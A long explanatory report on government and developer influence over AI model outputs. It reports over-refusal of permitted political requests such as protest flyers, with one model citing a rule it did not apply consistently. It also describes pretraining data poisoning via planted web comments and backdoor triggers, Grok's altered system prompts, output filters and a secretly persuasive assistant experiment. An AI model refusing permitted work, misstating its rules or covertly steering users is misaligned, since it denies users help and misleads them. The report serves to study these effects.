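A model can memorize propaganda without repeating its opinions, so the team tested whether training on the text changes a model's answers. They further pre-trained copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers on similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. The team then gave every copy the same English-language post-training so that it could answer questions.

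GPT-4o compared each copy's answers about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with about half the time expected if the extra text had made no difference. All three kinds of text raised this figure, so Chinese-language writing in general accounts for part of the effect, but scripted news raised it most.

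In one example, the original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. It still answered yes after further training on 64,000 ordinary web pages, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles instead, it answered that China "is a democratic country." The effect also carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

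This experiment is the best evidence that state news can cause a slant, because the researchers controlled what each copy was trained on. It may overstate the effect of the same news on a commercial model. The copies were trained on the scripted articles late in the process, and models tend to retain recent text better. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could dilute the effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they don't know how closely either experiment matches the way companies train their products.

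### One question, two languages

If Chinese state news affects commercial models, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language each came from. The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese as more favorable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance.

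AI judges found the same pattern in other models, and more capable models showed it more often. Claude Sonnet's answers favored China more in Chinese 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The team then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the people who speak its main language. A government in such a country can influence much of what people write about its politics in that language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the local one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same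 languages, so it wasn't caused by models giving more polite answers in some languages than in others.

This comparison can't show that scripted news is responsible. Even if the state never tells newspapers what to print, people in a repressive country may avoid criticizing their leaders online out of fear, which is also a form of government influence.

Companies had retired most of the tested models by the time the research appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, so the team repeated the comparisons on newer ones. *Model Audit*, on the project's website, covers nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro only because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also persists. Unlike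 the original study, the new tests left out any question a model refused in either language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions in the country comparison.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* predicts that governments will start influencing models deliberately, if they aren't already.

### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues extended the search well beyond China in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026). They extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a large public training dataset, and labeled each outlet by how much its government controls it. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

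Among the English-language state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. It rose at first because controlled outlets' pages more than doubled around 2016. From late 2024, it rose because independent broadcasters' pages fell several-fold as publishers blocked the programs that collect text for training. Independent broadcasters that block these programs to protect their work may therefore be increasing state propaganda's share of the text collected.

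The 93 percent figure is based on applying 2025 labels to every year, and those labels are the first to count the parent agency of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, as controlled. With labels from 2022, the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent. State media of every kind made up only 0.19 percent of all English pages in 2025, down from 0.36 percent in 2013.

State media is much more prominent in languages with little other text online. It supplied 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones, and more than half of those state media pages came from controlled outlets. But a high share of state media is not always a sign of propaganda. State media also supplied 7.7 percent of pages in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and all of those came from independent broadcasters.

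For Chinese, the figure was only 0.2 percent, lower than the 1.64 percent Waight and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, which left out copies elsewhere. Those copies made up most of the matches Waight's team found.

### Planting text on purpose

A government could try to influence models without owning a newspaper, by planting comments on web pages that may be collected as training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random page would end up in a training collection. They simulated the process to avoid spamming real websites. About 3.4 percent of pages had comment sections, 72 percent of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5 percent of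 those survived quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13 percent.

At those odds, a single comment would probably fail, but an automated campaign could succeed. Earlier research found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. An attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many into a collection, and Graf and colleagues consider this feasible. Changing a model's opinion of a government may take far more text than planting a trigger.

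They also trained small models on text that favored one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The models picked up the preference, but ordinary post-training removed much of it. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one roughly ten times larger kept less than 15 percent. If this holds for commercial models, which are even larger, post-training may offer some protection against planted opinions. The language gap that Waight's team found suggests the protection is incomplete.

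This kind of influence costs almost nothing extra for a government that already controls its press. It can also last a long time, because the text stays on the web, where it can end up in the training data of later models, including those of other developers. A developer that finds the text after training may have to retrain the model from scratch to remove its influence completely.

A government can also work through the developer, which decides what to filter out of its training data. According to Ball and Hackemann, Chinese companies remove "problematic" information before training, and the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for domestic models. The company has to cooperate and pay to train a new model before the change takes effect.

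### Post-training: how a principle becomes an answer

In post-training, the model learns to predict example answers word by word, as it did with web pages. The developer then uses thousands of raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a *reward model*, a separate program that scores answers. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88 percent chance. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

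Raters can introduce a slant without meaning to. Timoneda explains that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with its users.

A developer can steer this process more directly with written principles. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" method, the model criticizes and revises its answers against a list of principles, and an AI judge uses the same list to choose between answers. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" teaches a model to reason about written policies before it replies.

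Suppose a user asks, "Should the minimum wage go up?" and the model usually answers yes. The developer writes a principle that answers should explain the main positions and endorse none when people disagree because of their values. The model then generates two answers. One recommends an increase. The other explains that an increase would raise many workers' pay but might put some of them out of work, and that people weigh those effects differently. The AI judge applies the principle and picks the balanced answer. After many such comparisons on many subjects, the reward model scores balanced answers higher, and training makes them the default. The user never sees the principle, which need not appear in the conversation.

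If a government opposed to the increase persuaded the developer to add a line saying that answers about economic policy should reflect the government's position, the judge would start to prefer answers that dwell on job losses. The developer would have to repeat the comparisons and the training, but it could use the same software, questions and judge.

Producing slanted example answers is also fairly easy. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 pairs of political prompts and answered each prompt from one of four editorial perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The goal was to make a model more even-handed, but someone with a different goal could keep only the answers from one side.

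### What the companies' principles ask for

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions on a contested question fairly and have no agenda of their own. They can still argue for one side if a user asks.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people with opposing politics. It says Claude should use neutral wording, offer balanced information and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues, such as the ethics of abortion, to itself. But Claude should plainly state clear facts, such as that the Earth is round, even when some people won't like them.

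Many political arguments fall between those two examples. Whether a tariff raised prices is a factual question, but the evidence may be incomplete and the government may dispute it. A company could please an official by treating such a question as contested when it had previously treated it as settled. It could do this without changing the wording of its principles, so comparing them over time would not reveal the shift.

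### Does the slant come from the data or the developer?

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data is public. It uses AI classifiers to label samples of the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

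Most documents were neutral. Among the rest, the pre-training collections contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The post-training data, which was available only for OLMo, had less political content but leaned further left, by about 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference comparisons. The classifiers missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

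The researchers also asked each model to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides. Because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, they phrased each statement in 72 ways and repeated each version 30 times. They compared the models' positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions in the training data. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. OLMo leaned in the same directions before and after post-training.

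Ceron and colleagues caution that this correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the models' positions. It also rests on only eight issues, and the pre-training collections were so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's answers would probably have matched almost any of them. Still, the results suggest that a model can lean left without anyone at the company or in government having decided that it should.

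In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) reached a different conclusion about attitudes toward countries. They compared seven models before and after post-training by having each choose which country had acted more justifiably in invented disputes, such as one in which a country shoots down another's aircraft. To check that the choices reflected a real preference, they also swapped the countries' roles and asked which country had acted less justifiably.

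Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 slightly disfavored China, though its odds were not significantly different from even. After post-training, it favored China by about 18 to 1. All three Western models shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese models shifted in its favor. But Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly pro-China, so the general pattern depends on small shifts in a small sample.

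Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their multiple-choice test could have missed a bias that a model already had before post-training. Such a bias would reconcile their results with those of Waight and colleagues. Pre-training could give a model both the official and the critical account of an event, and post-training could determine which one it tends to express. The two studies also covered different topics, since favoring China in a border incident isn't the same as praising its leaders.

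Chinese regulation isn't the only possible reason for Qwen's shift. Alibaba may have chosen example answers to suit Chinese customers, and its raters may simply share the view of foreign disputes that is common in China.

Post-training requires access to the model's weights and to people who know how to train it. It costs much less than pre-training, and its effects last until someone trains the model again. Ball and Hackemann consider these changes shallower than those from pre-training, because further training can remove them and clever prompts can sometimes get around them. Anyone with enough computing power, including a government that has no dealings with the developer, can post-train an open-weight model.

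### System prompts: Grok in May and July 2025

A system prompt can override much of what a model learned earlier. Timoneda cites research which found that a political persona assigned in the system prompt determines the answer, regardless of which model is used.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI acknowledged the next day that someone had changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its usual review. Ball and Hackemann instead treat the episode as part of a deliberate effort to make Grok promote Elon Musk's politics, but in both accounts the change came from inside the company.

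Grok's praise of Hitler in July followed another change to its instructions. xAI had told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them well. But in a later apology, the company mostly blamed other instructions, which told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. Grok had copied the extremism of some users. The company said the faulty instructions were active for 16 hours and the underlying model had not changed.

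These instructions also came from inside xAI. Musk was advising President Trump in May, and the administration was making similar claims about white South Africans, but that doesn't show that an official requested either change. The episodes demonstrate that if an official did make such a request, a few employees could change the answers overnight. They could also change them back the next day, so a government that wanted a lasting effect would have to make sure the instructions stayed in place.

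xAI presumably didn't want an assistant that discussed South Africa in conversations about baseball. Users noticed precisely because the answers were so strange, and a more skillful instruction, such as one to mention a policy's benefits first, might have gone unnoticed.

### Filters and search results

An output filter can change what users learn without adding any text. It typically gives each answer a risk score and blocks those above a limit. If an official persuades the company to lower the limit for criticism of the president, the filter blocks more critical answers but still lets flattering ones through.

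The filter's effect is harder to notice if the software has the model generate another answer after blocking one. For example, a model might criticize a policy in seven out of ten answers and praise it in three. If the filter rejects every critical answer, all users see praise, and the model produced each answer they see.

Building a good filter takes some expertise, but Ball and Hackemann note that existing models make this increasingly easy. The company can adjust or remove the filter without retraining the assistant. The filter is part of the service, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it independently without the filter.

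Search, by contrast, adds material. When an assistant searches the web, its software finds relevant pages and gives the model passages from them to use in writing its answer. The same model can therefore give different answers if the search returns different pages.

Li and colleagues tested this by asking four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, in the languages of the countries that claim them. They gave the models access to state media from those countries. When a model had access only to media from the country whose language the question was in, its answers moved toward that country's claim. The effect was strongest with articles the country had published in English for foreign readers. When the models had access to articles from every country that claimed a territory, their answers were more consistent across languages.

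State media also made the models less accurate in 8 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in 2. But the researchers defined accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia, so an answer that departs from Wikipedia counts as less accurate even where Wikipedia's account is open to dispute. They used older models, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may judge their sources better.

A government can exploit an assistant's search without the developer's help by publishing free articles that are easy to find. This influence lasts only as long as the assistant keeps finding those articles, and users may be able to spot it if the assistant cites its sources. With the developer's help, the government could have a rival newspaper removed from the results, and users couldn't tell from the citations that anything was missing.

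### Who chooses what a model should value?

Researchers use the word *alignment* for work that makes AI systems behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann, who presented their paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, object that this definition doesn't specify which people. The techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They argue that every improvement in these techniques helps whoever sets the goal, including a government that wants to hide something.

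They compare the techniques by what a would-be censor needs and how deep the change goes:

| | Pre-training filters | Post-training | System prompts and output filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training process | Model weights | Running service |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
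| Depth | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The comparison helps in judging what a government could get from a reluctant company. An official who wants a quick concession would probably ask for a new instruction or filter, since the company can supply one with little effort and withdraw it later. Such a change is "superficial" in its effect on the model, but it can still affect users. Grok's instructions, for example, changed what people read without changing the model's weights.

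The table also assumes that the censor has access to some part of the system. A government that fills the web with its own news has no such access and doesn't pay for the computing. Ball and Hackemann discuss this indirect influence elsewhere in their paper, but the costs in the table apply to a censor working through the developer.

A government can censor AI without alignment techniques by banning a model, as China has done with Western ones. But a ban deprives the country of a useful product, and everyone knows about it. With good alignment techniques, a government can keep an assistant that writes excellent software and gives the official account of a protest. Better techniques therefore reduce the drawbacks of censorship for the government.

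Another objection is that constitutions and independent courts prevent this kind of abuse in democracies. Ball and Hackemann accept that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering companies to censor their models, but they point out that it may also protect an owner who slants a model voluntarily. To outsiders, a company that quietly gave in to an official could look much the same as one whose owner chose the slant.

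The best reply to them is that developers need the same techniques to undo influence already in the model. Without post-training, an assistant would pass on whatever its training text contained, including the scripted news that Waight and colleagues found. In Graf's experiments, post-training removed most of the planted preference in the larger models, even though it wasn't designed to. If responsible developers gave up these techniques, governments that already control their own media would lose little and might gain influence over everyone else's assistants.

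Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, so this reply counts against a more radical position than theirs. They propose outside audits, better tests for censorship and enough competition that users can leave a slanted assistant. Competition would help most against a slant that one company introduced, as at xAI. It would help less against a slant that comes from state news in the training text, since all nine of the newer models that Waight's team tested, from five companies, gave more favorable answers about China's government in Chinese.

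## How much government influence shows in today's answers?

Researchers, journalists and AI companies have all tested finished assistants for political slant. They have found a good deal of it but have had much less success showing where it comes from.

### Who will write a flyer against a king?

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models protect some governments from criticism more than others. The board is a body of 20 experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees, and the board says the company had no role in the research. The study included one of Meta's own models, which did not perform especially well.

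In March 2026 the board sent seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job. The other two asked for a justification of violence and a limerick endorsing it. The requests covered ten places and four targets in each, including a named leader and the government as a whole. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The board sent each request five times and, after a few technical failures, had 13,524 responses.

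On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests for a flyer or limerick about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the freer places. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
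| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some refusals cited rules that the models did not follow consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once explaining that it couldn't target world leaders "regardless of country." It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A model's account of its own behavior is unreliable, so this explanation doesn't show that Anthropic had such a rule.

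Asking for a hostile flyer doesn't test an assistant's default narrative, because the user has already chosen the slant. The opinion questions come closer, and the models refused to answer them 41 percent of the time for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, which a repressive government would probably not want. But they were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Among answers advising against protest, 57 percent of those about restrictive countries mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent of those about freer countries. The models may have been trying to keep users out of prison. The Oversight Board sent every request from Australia, and it points out that this caution makes little sense for someone in Brisbane who wants to demonstrate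 against China's government.

The board's two groups of countries differ in many ways besides their laws. Liu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by changing only the setting of a request. The four Chinese models they tested refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those set in an invented place. For example, Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

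The four American models showed a smaller version of the same gap, refusing 23 percent of the requests about China and almost none of the others. They also refused 15 percent of requests to help organize people, but fewer than 1 percent of requests to express an opinion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't have to follow Chinese censorship law when they serve Americans, so a legal duty is unlikely to explain the refusals.

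Simpler comparisons can miss this pattern. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with equally harmful requests about other subjects. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for the political requests, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance. Counting only open refusals can also mislead, because models can deflect a request without refusing it. When Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese, the Chinese models did this for 23 percent of political requests, compared with 2 percent in English.

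### How do testers define bias?

Tests of AI assistants on American political topics mostly look for a lean to the left or right. In a Washington Post test described in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time. The Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, used more than two dozen questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and told each model to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

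The Post tested AI models on about 29 issues, according to a Taiwanese news report, SUN MEDIA's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 percent of the time, gave both sides 47 percent of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments, according to the report. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer just once, and it endorsed left-leaning positions such as abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave left-leaning ones more often.

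OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect normal use, in which Claude has more room for context. That is a reasonable objection to the 30-word limit, since a model with room for only one argument may leave out the other side. But Gemini gave both sides 93 percent of the time under the same limit, so the limit can't explain why the models differed so much.

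Gemini's result also shows a weakness in treating "both sides" as the ideal. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources. The Post's method counts this as balance, though many readers would consider it a failure of judgment.

OpenAI uses a broader definition of bias in its own test. According to *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5*, the company wrote 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from liberal to conservative. The Decoder lists the faults for which a model can lose points: one-sided coverage, personal opinions, unjustified refusals, and either dismissing or reinforcing the user's political viewpoint.

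OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT responses showed political bias. The figure is so low partly because most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics. But even if only one response in twenty concerned politics, fewer than one political response in 500 would count as biased. The Post got a very different result, mainly because it asked only about contested issues and counted any answer that left out one side. Brookings complains that OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to repeat its test.

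Anthropic tests whether models treat opposite requests equally. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens health care, and its partner asks for an argument that the law weakens it. A model loses points if it writes three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* reports 1,350 paired prompts. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported scores of 97 percent for Gemini, 96 for Grok, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic scored its own newer models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, at 95 and 96 percent.

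Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has published its prompts and method, but the scores depend partly on which AI model grades the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading 250 prompts with GPT-5 instead of Claude. Their grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

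A model can treat opposing requests equally and still give slanted answers by default. Claude may argue both sides well when users ask it to attack and then defend a law, but mention only the arguments in favor when they ask whether the law is good. Anthropic's test would detect a model that won't argue for one side, while the Post's would detect one that omits a side unless the user brings it up. High scores on Anthropic's test are therefore compatible with poor results on the Post's.

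In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used pairs of subjects instead of pairs of arguments. They gave models the same instruction about each subject in a pair, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, then compared the tone and helpfulness of the answers. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering a milder version instead. It scored 38 percent for consistent tone and 76 percent for helpfulness. The two scores can conflict because a model that hedges everything sounds consistent but isn't much use, while one that enthusiastically argues any case is helpful but may be unfair to both subjects. No pair is perfectly matched, either. Christianity and Islam have different histories, so a fair critic wouldn't write identical essays about them.

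Results also depend on which version of a product is tested. On Brookings' multiple-choice quizzes, Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, was the most conservative of seven. In the Post's test, it gave left-leaning answers 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed Arya between the tests, but the methods also differed. Brookings used the chatbot that Gab's customers use, while the Post reached the model through a developer connection and supplied its own system prompt. The Post may therefore have tested the model without Gab's instructions, which could help explain the difference if Arya's conservatism comes mostly from them. Anthropic says it puts instructions on political neutrality into every conversation on its Claude.ai website, so a test through a developer connection could miss those as well. The Oversight Board also used developer connections and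 switched off the hosting services' extra safety filters.

### Which cause fits the pattern?

Even a perfect measurement of slant would not show what caused it. Suppose an assistant won't write a flyer against Thailand's king. It may have learned from text by people who were afraid to criticize him. Raters may have preferred cautious answers to any request involving a protest. The developer may have written a rule about local laws, or it may want to avoid trouble because it hopes to do business in Thailand. An official may also have asked for the refusal.

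The Oversight Board says it can't identify the cause, but its results make some explanations less likely. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of the critical requests about restrictive countries, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. If a government had pressed Google to block such criticism, or if Google had adopted a general policy against it, both models should have refused some of these requests. Differences in how Google trained the two are a more plausible explanation.

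Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the critical requests about its authorities, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four freer places. Taiwanese speech law can't explain the refusals. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because China claims the island. If so, Chinese influence could have reached the model indirectly, through the way people write about Taiwan. But the refusals would look the same if the model were only being cautious about an international dispute.

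On American topics, government pressure is easier to rule out as the source of the slant. The Trump administration has campaigned against "woke" AI since July 2025, yet almost a year later GPT-5.5 still endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and a national popular vote. The training text and the raters' preferences are more obvious sources. The campaign may still have had some effect, since GPT-5.5 might have leaned even further left without it, but a single round of testing can't show whether it did.

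### How to test for the effect of an order

A researcher could compare a company's answers before and after the government acts. In an invented example, an assistant in June 2025 gives balanced answers 47 percent of the time on topics that the July executive order names, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A year later, the company's newer model does so 58 percent of the time. On political topics that the order doesn't name, such as farm subsidies, the figure rises from 46 to 49 percent.

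The company may have become better at balance in general, and the other topics suggest that this accounts for about 3 points of the 11-point rise. Subtracting those 3 points gives an estimate of the order's effect: (58 − 47) − (49 − 46) = 8 points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that, without the order, both groups of topics would have changed by the same amount.

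The researcher should first check whether the 8 points could be due to chance. If each of the four percentages were based on 1,000 independent answers, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, so some real difference would be likely. With only 200 answers each, the margin would be about 14 points, and the result would be consistent with no difference. Asking more questions is better than repeating a few many times, because with only a few, one oddly worded question could distort the average.

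Even if the difference is real, the order is only one possible cause. Customers may have complained about the same topics that annoyed the president. The company may have improved its worst answers first, and officials may have named those topics because the answers were bad. New court rulings or a change in public debate could have altered the training text on race and gender but not on farm subsidies. New raters might also have different views on race and gender.

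Other problems could hide an effect. If the company responded to the order by making its model more balanced on every topic, the other topics would improve too, and subtracting their improvement would remove part of the order's effect. If the company began changing the model after the November 2024 election because it expected such an order, the June 2025 answers would already include some of the effect.

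Comparing companies and product versions would help show whether the purchasing rules explain the 8-point difference. They would be a weak explanation if a developer with no American government business showed the same difference, and a strong one if it appeared only in the version sold to federal agencies.

### Why the model's date matters

This works only if the researcher knows which model gave each answer. Companies often change a model without changing its name. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, people who chose GPT-5.6 Sol got the new version in ChatGPT but the July version in the company's coding tool, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Two testers could therefore accurately report different results for "GPT-5.6 Sol" on the same day.

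*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed, though the model's name was the same. If political answers drifted that much, researchers could mistake a routine update for the effect of a government order. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports changes within a few weeks, including a mid-month change that Mistral made to its system.

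A model can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't been changed. When researchers put the same questions twice to the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2.8 percent of GPT-3.5's answers and 7.0 percent of GPT-4's were inconsistent. A tester needs to measure this inconsistency first, then look for a larger change. The tester also has to save the old answers, because companies retire models. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, but nobody can now put new questions to Grok 3.

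### Studies that span July 2025

A few studies cover models from both before and after the order, but none of them compares the topics it names with other topics.

Brookings comes closest to answering this for the main consumer assistants. It compared quiz answers from late 2025 with David Rozado's 2024 results, using the same wording, and found that only Grok had shifted significantly. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test, but Pew's quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal." These quizzes would probably reveal a large change in the models' stated views but could easily miss a softer description of one policy.

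Brookings did find a big change at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 had regularly answered the quiz questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, refused far more often. This increase in refusals is not a shift to the right. Brookings suggests that Anthropic may have added safeguards against answering political questions. The timing is consistent with a response to Washington, but also with Anthropic's stated aim of treating opposing views fairly, for which it was then developing a test.

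Phan and colleagues scored releases from before and after July 2025 and found no steady trend. Grok's score for consistent tone fell from 47 percent in Grok 4.1 Fast to 25 percent in the later Grok 4.3. Such large differences between releases from one company would make it hard to spot a modest effect of government pressure.

The best source of older answers may be *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which questioned models almost daily during the campaign. The paper leaves changes in political leaning to future work, but a researcher could ask current models the same questions and compare their answers with this baseline from before the administration took office. The project might include few questions about the topics in the order, since it was designed to study an election.

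### Does a slanted assistant change anyone's mind?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this outside the usual short survey. They built an assistant with features such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. They paid participants for having at least ten conversations a week.

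After eight weeks, the secret instruction had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. (A standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary.) Some of the other participants had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open argument would have shifted 21 percent of voters and the secret campaign about 1 percent, though the estimate for the secret campaign is so uncertain that the true shift could be zero.

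The secret version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it brought up the subject, it typically wrote about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open debate. The lack of openings doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest but were no more persuaded.

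The experiment is much more convincing than the one on navy television dramas, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions. But it tested an assistant that raised a subject users hadn't asked about. A government that changed an assistant's default on tariffs would mostly affect people who asked about tariffs, and they would read a whole answer about them.

A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to this. Before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Some got a version instructed to present social media positively, while others got one that balanced its benefits and harms. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a slanted answer can have a modest, lasting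 influence on people who discuss the topic. The effect may not be as large on subjects where people already have firm opinions, such as abortion.

Few people have such conversations unless they are paid to. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues and only 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. With hundreds of millions of users, that is still a lot of conversations, and a very small average effect could matter in a close election.

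Users of the secretly persuasive version also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as everyone else during the study. They knew they were being studied, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary customers.

An assistant can lose influence when users suspect it of bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less successful at changing the minds of those who had first read a warning that it was biased against their party. An official who publicly accuses an assistant of bias might therefore reduce its influence on the official's supporters even if the company never changes an answer.

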